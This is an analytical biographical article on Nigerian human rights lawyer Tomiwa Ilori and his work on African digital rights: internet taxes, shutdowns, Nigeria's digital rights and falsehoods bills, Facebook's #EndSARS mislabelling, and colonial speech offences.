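# Tomiwa Ilori: Nigerian researcher on digital rights and human rights law

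## Legal training and first digital rights work in Nigeria and Uganda

Tomiwa Ilori is a Nigerian lawyer who studies how human rights law applies to the internet, social media platforms and newer technologies in Africa. He is a senior researcher on technology at Human Rights Watch and holds a doctorate in law from the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Over about ten years, he has worked with more than twenty organisations as a legal adviser, consultant or researcher, according to his Human Rights Watch staff page, *Tomiwa Ilori*.

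Ilori works on digital rights, which are human rights, such as free expression and privacy, as they apply to the internet and digital technology. The Nigerian lawyer Olumide Babalola holds that these are existing legal rights in a new setting. Other scholars, among them Hintz and Dencik, treat them as a separate category because platforms create risks that older human rights law did not anticipate. Paradigm Initiative's *Assessing the Need for a National Action Plan on Digital Rights* (2025) describes this debate and includes a third position that bears more directly on Ilori's early work. Adeboye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation with roots in Nigeria, once defined digital rights as the application of existing rights to new technology. He came to think that definition naive, since for most people the pressing matter is whether they can get online at all and what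 it costs them.

Much of Ilori's writing is about when a state may limit free expression, online or offline. Under the three-part test usually applied in international law, a limit must rest on a clear law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Ilori discussed the test in an interview with David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, some time after June 2024. He said that a vague law fails the test, and so does a blanket appeal to "national security", because the state has to name the specific interest it is protecting. A limit must also meet all three requirements, so a disproportionate measure fails even if it is based on a clear law.

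Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send a "grossly offensive" message by computer, or a message the sender knew to be false and meant to cause "annoyance" or "inconvenience". In *Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2020), a Nigerian non-governmental organisation, with Babalola as its lawyer, challenged the section before the ECOWAS Court of Justice, the regional court for West Africa. It argued that the Act left "offensive" undefined, so people couldn't know in advance what they could be imprisoned for, and that ordinary journalism might well qualify. Nigeria replied that a democratic parliament had passed the section and an elected president had signed it. This reply addresses whether a law exists, but not whether it is clear or whether prison is a proportionate response to annoyance.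 The court found that section 24 violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend it, as Sahara Reporters (2020) reported, but dismissed the organisation's other claims for lack of evidence.

### Degrees in Ife, Lagos and Pretoria

Ilori earned his first law degree, an LLB, at Obafemi Awolowo University in Ife, in south-western Nigeria. He then earned the BL at the Nigerian Law School, which prepares law graduates for practice. His master's, an LLM, is from the Centre for Human Rights in the University of Pretoria's Faculty of Law, where he later took his doctorate. He lists these degrees on his author page at The Conversation. The Centre's staff page, *Dr Tomiwa Ilori*, lists the same degrees and places the BL in Lagos.

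Neither page gives dates for the degrees. His master's was the Centre's programme in Human Rights and Democratisation in Africa. He had probably finished it by 21 February 2019, when his byline on the law blog AfricLaw was already "LLD Candidate" (doctoral candidate).

### Paradigm Initiative and the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill

At Paradigm Initiative, Ilori gave legal support for the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill, a proposed Nigerian statute, and worked on policy briefs and on advocacy for internet freedom elsewhere in Africa. This account comes from the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a research and advocacy organisation in Kampala that later took him on as a fellow. CIPESA does not date the job or specify what the legal support involved, so it is unclear which clauses, if any, he wrote. It also describes the bill as the first digital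 rights legislation in Africa, although the bill has never become law.

Paradigm Initiative conceived the bill in 2015. The fullest version of the text is Nigeria's House of Representatives' *Digital Rights and Freedom Bill* (2019), which carries 2019 in its heading but ends with a note that the House passed it on 19 December 2017. Its core is a set of limits on what the state can do to people online:

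- A company could hand over a user's private data only on a court warrant, and the user would have to hear about the request.
- People could use tools that protect their anonymity. A court could order the unmasking of an author, but only with reasons.
- The government could not make internet companies block or remove content, or disclose information about users, without a court's permission.
- Anyone who felt defamed online would have to bring a civil claim, and could not use state power to harass the person who wrote the post.

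Clause 6 of the bill would have written the three-part test into Nigerian law almost word for word, and the bill's definitions gave the test some force. A restriction would count as "necessary and proportionate" only if it answered a pressing and substantial need, used the least restrictive means available, and did enough good to outweigh the harm to expression. Restrictions based on national security faced a stricter rule. The state would have to show that the speaker intended to incite imminent violence, that the words were likely to incite it, and that the words and the violence were directly and immediately connected. Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act would probably have failed these tests.

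The draft also had problems. Clause 5 allowed restrictions under the Constitution, the Freedom of Information Act and "other relevant legislations", which on a plain reading would still allow restrictions under the Cybercrimes Act. A later provision gives precedence to whichever rule is most favourable to free expression, so a sympathetic court could probably have avoided that result. The ban on hate speech covered words merely "capable of inciting" "prejudicial action" against a group by "disparaging" it. It's hard to see how "disparaging" and "prejudicial action" would meet the bill's own requirement that speech restrictions be narrow and precise. A person convicted of publishing hate speech online would have faced at least a year in prison or a fine of at least one million naira. Where deaths and destruction followed, the penalty would have been at least seven years in prison, a fine of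 at least five million naira, or both.

The bill, sponsored by Chukwuemeka Ujam, reached the National Assembly in 2016 and passed second reading in the House that June, according to Nigeria Communications Week. The House passed it in December 2017 and the Senate in March 2018, according to Freedom House, a US organisation that rates countries on political and internet freedom. The Assembly did not send it to President Muhammadu Buhari until 5 February 2019, according to Paradigm Initiative's own statement in the Nigeria Communications Week article *PI Decries President Buhari’s Refusal to Assent to Digital Rights Bill*.

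Buhari refused to sign the digital rights bill in March 2019. In a letter to the Senate, he complained that it covered "too many technical subjects" without addressing any of them in depth, and that other pending bills already dealt with some of them. Adegoke replied in Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria’s president refused to sign its digital rights bill, what happens now?* that the president had mistaken a rights bill for a technical one, and that it dealt with surveillance or censorship only where these affected rights the Constitution already guaranteed.

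Adegoke's reply works for the clauses on privacy and expression, but much less well for the rest of the bill. The bill also covered the pricing of internet traffic, the inheritance of passwords and digital photographs, the financial transparency of online courses, teacher training, and the recognition of digital badges. These provisions gave a president who wanted to refuse the bill a real reason to do so.

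Supporters brought the bill back later in 2019, led by the legislator Mohammed Tahir Monguno. Techpoint Africa presented it as a possible antidote to two other bills before the Assembly, one on internet falsehoods and the other on hate speech. The reintroduced bill did not become law either. Chris Nwonta sponsors the current version, HB 1739, which dates from 2024. According to MyJoyOnline, Paradigm Initiative reviewed the president's reasons for refusing the bill, and the revised text incorporates comments from government, civil society and companies.

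Meanwhile, part of what the bill covers became law through other legislation. Nigeria passed a Data Protection Act in 2023, and in February 2024 it amended section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act in response to the ECOWAS Court, according to Avocats Sans Frontières France's *The State of Digital Rights in Nigeria* (2026). In early 2025 a Nigerian organisation, SERAP, sued over the new wording, arguing that the authorities were still using it to stifle speech. The bill now has less to add on privacy and more existing law to fit around. At a retreat in Lagos in November 2025, legislators and civil society groups reviewed the draft and asked for careful review to align it with both Acts. They also asked the Assembly to consolidate its many pending bills on technology and AI, according to Paradigm Initiative's *Legislators’ Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria’s Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation*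 (2026).

Paradigm Initiative seems to have adjusted its expectations. In its 2025 study, it still treats a binding digital rights law as the goal but recommends a national action plan as the first step. In January 2026, Avocats Sans Frontières France listed HB 1739 as awaiting its second reading in the House, a stage the original bill had cleared nearly ten years earlier.

Ilori also worked briefly at MainOne, a Nigerian company that runs an undersea internet cable. CIPESA mentions the job without giving a date or job title.

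### The CIPESA fellowship and the price of going online

During his master's, Ilori was a fellow at CIPESA through its partnership with Makerere University in Kampala and the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria. As a fellow, he worked on projects about internet freedom and what CIPESA calls the digital ecosystem in Africa. Again, there are no dates for the fellowship.

At some point Ilori lived in Kampala, where he had to pay a tax to use the internet. He told Greene about the tax when asked whether he had ever experienced censorship himself, though he said it "might not fit the technical definition". He reasoned that someone who has to choose between bread and the tax will buy bread and be left offline. Ilori could afford to pay, but he kept thinking about those who couldn't, and he concluded that pricing people out of access "qualifies as a kind of censorship".

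He doesn't say when this was. According to CCRVoices, a site on communication rights, Uganda introduced a daily fee for access to social media through its Excise Duty (Amendment) Act of 2018. The Kampala stay was likely the CIPESA fellowship, though neither Ilori nor CIPESA says so. If it was, it probably fell in 2018, since he was a doctoral candidate by February 2019. The fee added to already high mobile data prices. CCRVoices cites an estimate from the Alliance for Affordable Internet that one gigabyte cost the average user in Africa nearly 9% of a month's income, against about 1.5% in the Asia-Pacific region.

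Ilori (2019) made the argument at greater length in *A human rights approach to internet taxes in Africa*, a blog post published on 17 September 2019. It examined how charges in several countries had affected internet access and public revenue. Uganda was his clearest case. By his figures, more than three million people, 30% of those connected, had stopped using the internet a little over a year after the tax came in, and the government had collected just 17% of the revenue it had forecast. Rural users suffered more than urban ones. He wrote that a similar tax in Zambia had cut off more than 1.5 million users in a country where only 40% of people were online to begin with.

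Tanzania's 2018 regulations required bloggers and other producers of online content to pay a registration fee of more than US$900, which Ilori put at about the country's GDP per capita. Anyone who refused risked a fine of US$2,200, at least twelve months in prison, or both. So few people could afford the fee that it would raise almost no money, and Ilori inferred that its real purpose was to silence a growing online press.

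The post relies heavily on this inference from poor revenue to a hidden motive, which is stronger for some countries than for others. In Tanzania, the fee looks like a barrier when compared with what a blogger could conceivably earn, and that seems about the right comparison. In Uganda, a bad forecast would explain the shortfall just as well. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also reported that many Ugandans used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's traffic, to avoid the daily fee. Some of Ilori's three million lost users may therefore have been online all along, depending on how they were counted. The article also describes such taxes as attempts to stifle expression, as Ilori does. He also cites the Laffer curve, the idea that raising a tax rate past some point brings in less money. But Uganda's tax was new, and falling short of a forecast is not the same as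 losing revenue.

Ilori argues in the post that the taxes threaten expression, but surprisingly, most of the legal provisions he cites concern earning a living. These are Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Article 15 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the right-to-work clauses in the Tanzanian and Ugandan constitutions. He also cites a UN principle that fiscal policy must respect equality and non-discrimination. He does not apply the three-part test to any of the taxes.

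Doing so would have sharpened the argument. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists the aims for which a state may limit expression, such as protecting public order or other people's reputations, and raising money isn't among them. So if an internet tax counts as a limit on expression, revenue alone can't justify it. But it can be hard to decide whether a tax counts as a limit. A general sales tax also makes newspapers more expensive, and few people would call it censorship. Tanzania's fee is easy to classify as a limit, because it applies to the act of publishing and is backed by a prison term. Uganda's tax singled out social media, which puts it somewhere between a general sales tax and Tanzania's fee.

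Ilori thought Kenya's 15% duty on data services, charged on top of 16% value added tax, might do no meaningful harm because, by his figure, 85% of the country was already online. He therefore advised other governments to build affordable broadband first and tax it afterwards. He was more critical of Nigeria, which had considered an internet tax and dropped it. Its advertising regulator then proposed to charge for vetting online adverts, at US$70 for the ordinary service and up to US$800 for the fast one. Ilori pointed out that courts had already limited the regulator's fees to advertising practitioners, and that platforms were already checking adverts under their own rules. He expected small businesses to bear the cost.

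## Research at Pretoria on internet shutdowns and social media platforms, 2019 to 2021

While working on his doctorate, Ilori was a researcher in the Democracy, Transparency and Digital Rights Unit at the Centre for Human Rights. He also coordinated the Centre's alumni network for the master's programme he had completed. By July 2020, the unit appeared in his byline as the Expression, Information and Digital Rights Unit.

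Ilori wrote about internet shutdowns before he criticised internet taxes in 2019. A shutdown is a deliberate cut or slowing of internet access or of particular services, and it affects even people who could afford the taxes. In a February 2019 post on AfricLaw, Ilori described African governments as paranoid about a technology that could redefine state power, and dated the continent's first shutdown to Egypt on 28 January 2011. He later dated the first shutdown in sub-Saharan Africa to 2007, in Guinea, so Egypt's can't have been the first on the continent.

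### Counting the harm

The Guinea date comes from an article that Ilori wrote with Magnus Killander, a law professor at the Centre, and that TechCentral republished in July 2020. It summarises a research paper on shutdowns and democratic development in sub-Saharan Africa, which Ilori had written with colleagues whom the article does not name. They concluded that shutdowns had impeded the right to development, which the UN defines as everyone's entitlement to take part in and benefit from economic, social, cultural and political development.

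Ilori and Killander argue largely from examples. Cameroon cut off internet access in its English-speaking areas for more than 230 days between 2017 and 2018. A three-week shutdown in Somalia in 2017 kept patients from completing the online paperwork they needed for treatment and hindered humanitarian aid. Ilori and Killander also cite CIPESA's estimate that shutdowns cost the region US$237 million between 2015 and 2017.

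Ilori's longest work on these harms is *Life Interrupted*, a report for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a human rights group made up of technology companies, civil society groups and academics. GNI commissioned the research in 2020, according to Paradigm Initiative's *Global Network Initiative (GNI) DRIF21* (2021), a listing for an online event. In his article with Killander that July, Ilori had described GNI as a model for how companies and civil society could resist shutdowns together.

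The Initiative had already published one report on the GDP lost to shutdowns and another on their effects on human rights. Ilori studied their effects on daily life. He reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners and experts from universities, civil society, government and international organisations. The interviewees came from Benin, Burundi, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Egypt, Eritrea, Ethiopia, The Gambia, Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe, and he asked them how often shutdowns happened in their countries, how long they lasted and how much they cut off. They reported disruptions totalling more than 1,144 days across the eleven countries between 2011 and 2020, according to the Global Network Initiative's *New Report! Life Interrupted* (2021).

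That total is a rough indication of scale, because the Initiative uses "network disruptions" for anything from a blocked website to a national blackout, so the days in it are hardly equivalent. If the interviewees counted as Ilori and Killander did, Cameroon's 230 days would make up about a fifth of the total.

Ilori found that people often overlook the everyday consequences of shutdowns, which reach even those who have no internet access. This is the report's most useful finding, and the Somali case suggests how shutdowns can affect people who are offline, since a patient who has never used the internet may still depend on a clinic that does. The report also describes people missing public health information during the pandemic, not learning the results of an election, and losing access to digital payments. A summary of a talk Ilori gave on the report, Promise Institute's *Life Interrupted*,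 adds that some disruptions had restricted health care and schooling for years in places that had little of either, and had made it harder for people to work or seek advancement. The evidence comes largely from specialists, many of whom presumably opposed shutdowns already. They are better placed to say what kinds of harm occur than how common each kind is.

Ilori advised campaigners to work with companies, officials and other groups, to fit their arguments to local conditions, and to learn the details of Africa's regional human rights bodies. Evidence of how a shutdown affects daily life is useful in cases before those bodies, because a court deciding whether the shutdown was proportionate has to weigh what it achieved against the damage it did. The court can easily underestimate that damage if it considers only the people who wanted to post something.

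### Why Ilori thinks no shutdown is justified

In 2024, Greene asked Ilori whether a government could ever justify a shutdown. Ilori said "the simple answer is no" and described how governments defend shutdowns. They believe they may restrict free expression because it is not an absolute right, and they say they have no choice when online hate speech or misinformation could lead to violence offline. Some have even cited cheating in exams.

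Ilori accepts part of this. He agrees that states may restrict hate speech, which international law requires them to prohibit in some forms. His objection is to the method, and the three-part test shows why. Suppose a government cuts off a whole region because some users are calling for attacks on an ethnic group:

- It needs a law that clearly provides for cutting off the network.
- It needs a legitimate aim. Preventing the attacks would count, if that is really why the government acted.
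- The shutdown has to be necessary and proportionate. This is where Ilori thinks it fails, since it silences everyone in the region in order to stop a few people, when the government could have asked platforms to remove the particular posts.

Even a request to remove the posts must meet conditions. Ilori points to the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN text on when speech amounts to incitement. It requires a government to consider, among other things, the speaker's power, the audience and how likely violence is to follow. In his experience, governments skip this assessment and "usually go for the entire network".

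The argument is strong when removing posts would work, but that depends on a platform acting within hours, with moderators who can read the language, and Ilori has complained that Facebook neglects African languages. A government facing a riot could fairly reply that a takedown next week is no alternative to a shutdown. It would still have to show that a shutdown would reduce the violence rather than leave people unable to call for help or check a rumour, and I expect most governments would fail to show this.

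### An absolute rule, and the courts

The Global Network Initiative takes a slightly weaker position than Ilori, arguing in *Network Disruptions* that shutdowns "almost always" fail the requirements of necessity and proportionality. The difference would matter to a court considering a two-hour block on a single app during a massacre, but it probably matters little in other cases. An absolute rule also has the practical advantage of giving governments no exception to claim.

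Governments may well justify shutdowns in bad faith. Ilori and Killander wrote that governments usually shut down the internet to hide gross human rights violations. They cited a 2019 paper which found that, of 22 African countries that had disrupted internet access, 17 were authoritarian and the other five mixed democratic and authoritarian features. The timing of shutdowns, often around elections and protests, is better evidence of motive than these figures, which only show what kinds of governments order them.

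Ilori told Greene that he first experienced a shutdown in Nairobi, during the protests of June 2024. His email stopped working, his Twitter feed wouldn't load, and he felt helpless. The internet provider denied shutting anything down and blamed a cut undersea cable. If users can't tell an ordered shutdown from a technical fault, they will struggle to challenge the order in court.

Some legal challenges to shutdowns have succeeded. Zimbabwe's high court ruled in January 2019 that the government had exceeded its powers in ordering a shutdown during a protest, and the ECOWAS Court ruled against Togo in June 2020 over a 2017 shutdown. As Ilori and Killander describe it, the Zimbabwean ruling concerned who may order a shutdown, so it leaves open whether a properly authorised one could be lawful. More recently, the ECOWAS Court found Senegal's 2023 shutdown illegal, according to ADF Magazine's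 *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026). Campaigners have also gone to the East African Court of Justice over a five-day shutdown around Tanzania's October 2025 elections. They say the shutdown disrupted online banking and health services.

These rulings have not stopped shutdowns. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the most its coalition of campaigners has recorded, including 30 in 15 African countries. The Global Network Initiative noted another that coincided with Uganda's general election in January 2026. Delay is part of the problem. The shutdown in Togo disrupted protests that were long over when the court ruled almost three years later.

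### The Internet Falsehoods Bill

A government can also control what people say online by punishing them or ordering others to take it down. Nigeria's Protection from Internet Falsehoods, Manipulations and Other Related Matters Bill, which reached its second reading in the Senate in November 2019, would have allowed both. Ilori (2019) analysed the bill part by part the following month in *A socio-legal analysis of Nigeria’s Protection from Internet Falsehoods, Manipulations*.

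The bill made it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to transmit a statement that the sender knew or had reason to believe was false. The likely harms it listed included threats to national security, influence on an election and reduced public confidence in the government. More unusually, a law enforcement department that considered a post false could order its author to publish a correction or stop transmitting it. If the author refused, the department could require the Nigerian Communications Commission to order internet providers to block the page, and a provider that didn't faced a fine of up to ten million naira a day. An author had to appeal to the department before going to the High Court, and the order normally stayed in force in the meantime.

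Ilori argued that the bill failed the three-part test. Its terms were too vague for people to know what they could not say, it applied to people outside Nigeria, and its offences concerning elections and public confidence would cover ordinary criticism of the government. He also objected that it gave the police wide discretion they had no training to use. This last objection seems the most serious. Under the bill, the police would decide what counted as a "false statement of fact", including when the statement was about the police, though that phrase is clearer than "grossly offensive".

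Ilori went too far in writing that the bill purported to remove the courts' power to hear human rights cases, since by his own account the High Court could still set an order aside. The real problem was delay, because a correction order issued a week before an election would have had its effect before any judge saw it.

Ilori thought the bill "seemed to have been lifted" from Singapore's law on online falsehoods, passed that May. TheCable's *From title to content, Nigeria’s ‘social media bill’ is a ‘replica’* compared the two texts and reached the same conclusion, finding that the sponsor had changed only some of the terms. Ilori feared that the bill would spread to other African countries if Nigeria passed it. It was still a proposal in February 2022, when the Internet Society's *Internet Way of Networking* reported on a new study of its potential effects.

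In place of the bill, he recommended answering false speech with more speech, teaching history in schools, and teaching people to recognise false information, as he said Italy and Finland did. He also proposed an independent oversight body with equal representation for government, companies, civil society and academics. Five years later, he similarly told Greene that digital literacy and support for fact-checkers would achieve more than criminal penalties. These measures restrict far less speech, but most take years to work and do little against a rumour spreading on polling day. The oversight body might act faster, but Ilori didn't say how it would decide if its members disagreed, or whether companies would have to follow its decisions.

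His view of the companies was less settled. He objected that the bill would pressure them into carrying out unlawful orders, but also that it was too lenient on them because it shielded them from liability for what users posted. These objections are compatible if he wanted companies to be more open about content moderation (their decisions to remove, label, demote or keep posts) rather than more liable for individual posts, and he did ask for that openness. He also gave Twitter's rules as an example of how a company could restrict Nigerian politics. Twitter had just banned political advertising, including adverts that mentioned specific legislation, so nobody could have bought an advert there against this bill.

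### Facebook and the #EndSARS posts

In October 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave Ilori a much larger example when they mistakenly labelled images of Nigerian protests as false information. The protesters were using the hashtag #EndSARS to oppose the Special Anti-Robbery Squad (SARS), a police unit. On 20 October, soldiers fired on protesters at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos. Amnesty International put the death toll at twelve or more. The mislabelled images included a picture of a bloodstained Nigerian flag that had spread online as a symbol of the shooting. Two days after the shooting, Euronews reported in *Facebook admits to incorrectly labeling #EndSARS content as misinformation* (2020) that Facebook had apologised and said it had fixed the error.

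Ilori wrote about the episode in Slate's *Facebook’s Content Moderation Errors Are Costing Africa Too Much* (2020). He suggested that automated systems searching for false claims about the pandemic had confused the police unit with severe acute respiratory syndrome, also called SARS. When he asked Facebook what had happened, Kezia Anim-Addo, its head of communications for sub-Saharan Africa, described a failure of image matching. Fact-checkers had marked a doctored image about the SARS virus as false, and Facebook's software searched for copies to label as well. A technical error linked the doctored image to an unrelated one, so the software searched for copies of that image too, and the error spread through other images to those of the protests. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) later used the explanation Ilori had obtained.

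Facebook's account doesn't quite support Ilori's first suggestion, that its filters misread the hashtag. The company blamed a bad match between images, but didn't explain why its software made that match. Ilori proposed an alert system for African countries, through which staff watching the protests might have noticed in advance that the hashtag could confuse the filters. These staff could hardly have predicted a faulty image match, but they might have caught the wrong labels sooner. This mattered because the Nigerian army was calling reports of the shooting "fake news" on Twitter at the time.

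He compared the Nigerian case with Facebook's removal in 2016 of the photograph of nine-year-old Kim Phúc fleeing naked during the Vietnam War, and attributed both to a lack of context. This explanation fits the photograph better, because Facebook knew what the picture was but misjudged its importance, whereas in Nigeria the software misidentified the picture.

His complaint about secrecy is more convincing. When Ilori asked how Facebook would prevent a repeat in Africa, Anim-Addo did not answer directly. Ilori listed what outsiders still didn't know, including how many moderators covered Nigeria, which languages they read, when a person could overrule the software, and whether the company's Nairobi office and planned Lagos office would have any influence over moderation. Without those answers, nobody outside Facebook could judge whether it served African users worse than others, as he believed,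 or had made a mistake that could have happened anywhere.

Ilori examined the roles of both governments and companies in *How social media companies help African governments abuse “disinformation laws”* (2021), an article for Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West. He described internet users as caught between governments trying to regulate online harms and platforms that alternate between ignoring the harms and cracking down broadly on speech. He wrote that social media had helped protest movements grow and that bad regulation was undercutting those movements. The title's charge that companies help governments abuse these laws goes further than his 2019 analysis, in which companies mostly appeared as targets of government pressure. Under Nigeria's falsehoods bill, for example, companies could have become participants because the government would have needed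 them to carry out blocking and correction orders.

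## The doctoral thesis and the articles on colonial speech laws, 2022 to 2024

In his journalism, Ilori had criticised governments for abusing speech laws and platforms for going along with them. In his doctoral research, he examined where those laws came from and what should replace them. In 2022 the University of Pretoria awarded him the LLD, a research doctorate in law, for *A rights-respecting approach to preventing online harms, protecting online expression*, a thesis about how Nigeria and South Africa should govern speech on social media. Magnus Killander, with whom he had written about shutdowns, supervised the thesis, and Jay Aronson co-supervised it.

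Ilori argues in the thesis that the criminal codes of most former British colonies still contain colonial offences such as sedition, criminal defamation and publishing false information. In his view, these offences have shaped newer laws on cybercrime and make it harder both to prevent online harms and to protect online expression. He proposes that lawmakers should:

- repeal or amend the laws that violate free expression online;
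- write new rules on online harms together with platforms, national human rights institutions, UN and African Union human rights bodies, civil society groups and academics;
- anchor those rules in international human rights law;
- issue them first as soft law, meaning guidelines and similar texts without binding force, and turn them into statutes later.

Starting with soft law would let a country find out that a definition is too vague before anyone goes to prison under it. Soft law can't do much about the old offences, which stay in force until a parliament repeals them or a court strikes them down. A government that disliked the reforms could consult on guidelines for years while it kept prosecuting people, so the repeals shouldn't wait for the new rules.

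Nigeria has kept its colonial speech offences, but Ilori later wrote that South Africa treated defamation largely as a civil matter even under apartheid. He also cites Freedom House's ratings, in which South Africa was the only African country assessed that remained "free" online between 2009 and 2021. This fits his theory, but the countries differ in many other ways, and comparing only two can't show how much of the gap in online freedom comes from their speech laws.

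Ilori also held a postdoctoral research fellowship at the Centre and coordinated projects in its Expression, Information and Digital Rights Unit, according to the Centre for Human Rights. The Centre doesn't date either post, but he gave the fellowship as his affiliation in both of his 2024 journal articles. The Berggruen Institute, which works on democratic governance, AI, China's rise and the climate (*An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world*), also has a page with a short biography of him. The page mentions no role or project at the institute, so it isn't evidence that he worked there, and the reason for the listing is unclear.

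### How colonial offences reached the internet

*A Postcolonial Legal Critique of Online Expression in Africa* (Ilori, 2024) sets out the historical argument in detail. Ilori uses postcolonial legal theory, which studies how colonial powers imposed their law on other societies and what happened to the law those societies already had.

He therefore begins before colonial rule. The Ga-Dangme, around what is now Accra, valued debate and public speaking. In Bantu courts in southern Africa, both sides spoke freely before a panel, usually of three judges. Yoruba communities banished kings who misused their power. Ilori compares these practices with Western theories that defend free speech as a route to truth, democracy or self-fulfilment. He concludes that the ideas are too similar for anyone to fairly call free expression foreign to Africa.

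This part of the argument is personal for Ilori, who grew up in south-western Nigeria with a mother who liked to speak in Yoruba proverbs. He quoted two to Greene. "A kìí pa ohùn mọ agogo lẹ́nu" means, in his loose translation, that nobody can silence a clapperless bell, because making a sound is the bell's right. "Ọmọdé gbọ́n, àgbà gbọ́n, lafí dá ótù Ifẹ̀" is about the young and the old building a society together by sharing what they know.

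Colonial governments then brought in criminal codes that punished sedition, insult, blasphemy, criminal defamation and false news likely to cause fear and alarm. Ilori argues that one motive of colonial rule was to repress dissent. The new states could have dropped these offences at independence, but most kept them, and many later wrote similar ones into laws on cybercrime and electronic communications.

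His most detailed evidence for that last step comes from Nigeria, which has a Criminal Code and a separate Penal Code for the northern states. He matches offences in both codes with online ones:

| Offence | Older codes | Online counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Criminal Code s. 59; Penal Code s. 418 | Cybercrimes Act 2015, s. 24(1)(b) |
| Insult, including insult to religion | Criminal Code s. 399; Penal Code s. 204 | Cybercrimes Act 2015, s. 24(1)(b) |
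| Criminal defamation | Criminal Code s. 373; Penal Code s. 391 | Cybercrimes Act 2015, s. 24(1)(b) |
| Sedition | Criminal Code ss. 50–52; Penal Code ss. 416–422 | Internet Falsehoods Bill, s. 3 |

One clause of the Cybercrimes Act thus covers the same conduct as three older offences, which helps to explain why the police have found it so useful. The sedition row is weaker because its online counterpart was only a bill, and because Ilori thought in 2019 that the bill's drafters had copied it from Singapore. Governments today evidently borrow speech offences from each other as well as inheriting them from colonial rule.

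The matches between old and new laws are also looser outside Nigeria. Ilori compares Tanzania's 2015 offence of publishing false information online with older offences of sedition, stirring up ill will, hate speech, abusive language and insulting religion, none of which is about false news. Uganda's 1950 code did punish false news, but he pairs it with the online offences of cyberharassment, offensive communication and cyberstalking. These comparisons show that old and new laws both restrict speech, but not that legislators derived the new offences from the old ones.

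The last step involves platforms such as Facebook, which says it makes a post unavailable in a country if a legal review finds the post illegal under local law. Suppose an official asks Facebook to remove a post accusing a minister of theft, and the country's cybercrime law forbids false statements that cause annoyance. The company's lawyers can confirm that the law exists and that the post may break it, and Facebook then blocks the post there. Ilori objects that this review doesn't necessarily cover whether the law itself meets human rights standards. Platforms can therefore block speech under a colonial offence without anyone being prosecuted. However, he doesn't document a case of this from start to finish or count how often companies refuse such requests.

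### Kenya, Ghana and South Africa

Ilori sorts African legal systems by how directly colonial speech laws still operate in them. In a *linear* system, the colonial laws arrived directly and remain in use. Kenya is his main example. He lists seven sections of its Penal Code that contain speech offences, even though Kenya's constitution protects free expression and treaties require that protection. He also counts Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda as linear.

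A *semi-linear* system either never received colonial laws directly or has since reviewed them, but colonial ideas still influence how it limits speech. Ilori's examples are Ghana and Ethiopia. A *non-linear* system had contact with colonial law and has since reformed its speech offences or shown signs of doing so, as he says of South Africa.

Ghana's offence of spreading false information shows how the semi-linear pattern works. Ghana became independent in 1957, and its 1960 Criminal Code made spreading false information an offence. Section 76 of the 2008 Electronic Communications Act created an offence of false information for electronic messages. Ilori treats section 76 as the 1960 offence extended to electronic messages and considers it contrary to international law.

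Independent Ghana enacted both the 1960 Code and the 2008 Act, so the colonial link lies in whatever law the Code replaced. Ilori doesn't trace it that far, and he doesn't quote the Code or section 76. To show that one offence descends from the other, he would need to compare what the speaker must know, what harm the statement must threaten and how heavy the penalty is. An offence that covers any alarming rumour is very different from one limited to, say, false distress calls, even if both have "false information" in the heading.

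Ethiopia is a harder case for the theory. Ilori accepts that it was never colonised, yet its laws punish insult and criminal defamation much as Kenya's do. He attributes this to the influence of colonial legal structures. A simpler explanation is that many kinds of government want such offences, and colonial rule was one way of acquiring them. South Africa raises the opposite problem, because apartheid governments censored heavily without relying on criminal defamation. Reforming the offences on Ilori's list is probably necessary for free expression but plainly not enough.

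### What Ilori means by digital colonialism

Digital colonialism usually means the power that large technology companies from richer countries have over people in poorer ones. The closely related term data colonialism refers to those companies' extraction of personal data. Ilori uses digital colonialism to mean the survival of colonial speech offences in the laws that African governments now apply online. The main actor in his version is the African state, and companies matter mostly because they defer to those laws.

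Ilori acknowledges that colonialism "cannot be solely blamed", because African governments have continued to appropriate and repurpose the laws. He has to concede this, since some of these countries have been independent for more than sixty years, but it makes the label awkward. A minister who orders an arrest under a 2015 statute is making a choice, and calling the result colonialism may give that minister an excuse. Ilori tries to prevent this by including "successive African governments" among those responsible, but his definition then covers almost any bad speech law in a former colony.

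The evidence on indigenous societies is limited too. Ilori says his examples don't represent all of Africa and that he chose a few societies that resemble each other in certain respects. Several examples come from a single book by the economist George Ayittey. A fair survey would also look for societies that punished people for insulting a chief, and proverbs show what a community admires rather than how it treated its critics. But the argument doesn't depend on a full survey. If even a few African societies protected open criticism, a government can't dismiss free expression as a Western import. It is also awkward for such a government to defend sedition laws, which were imported from the West.

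A vague ban on false news fails the three-part test whoever wrote it, so this history is not needed to show that the offences are unlawful. Its value is mainly practical. If a country amends its cybercrime law but leaves its old criminal code unchanged, prosecutors can use the code instead.

### The 2019 Declaration and the use of soft law

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, gives freedom of expression weak protection. Article 9 protects the right to express and disseminate opinions "within the law", and governments have often read those words as permission to limit speech through any domestic law. The African Commission, which interprets the Charter, rejected this reading and held that "law" means international law.

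In November 2019, the Commission adopted a revised Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa. It replaced a version from 2002, when, by Ilori's figure, only 1% of Africans were online. Principle 22 requires states to repeal laws on sedition, insult and false news, to decriminalise defamation and to stop imprisoning people for it. Other principles cover shutdowns, the duties of internet companies, and surveillance and personal data. The privacy provisions fill a gap in the Charter, which contains no right to privacy.

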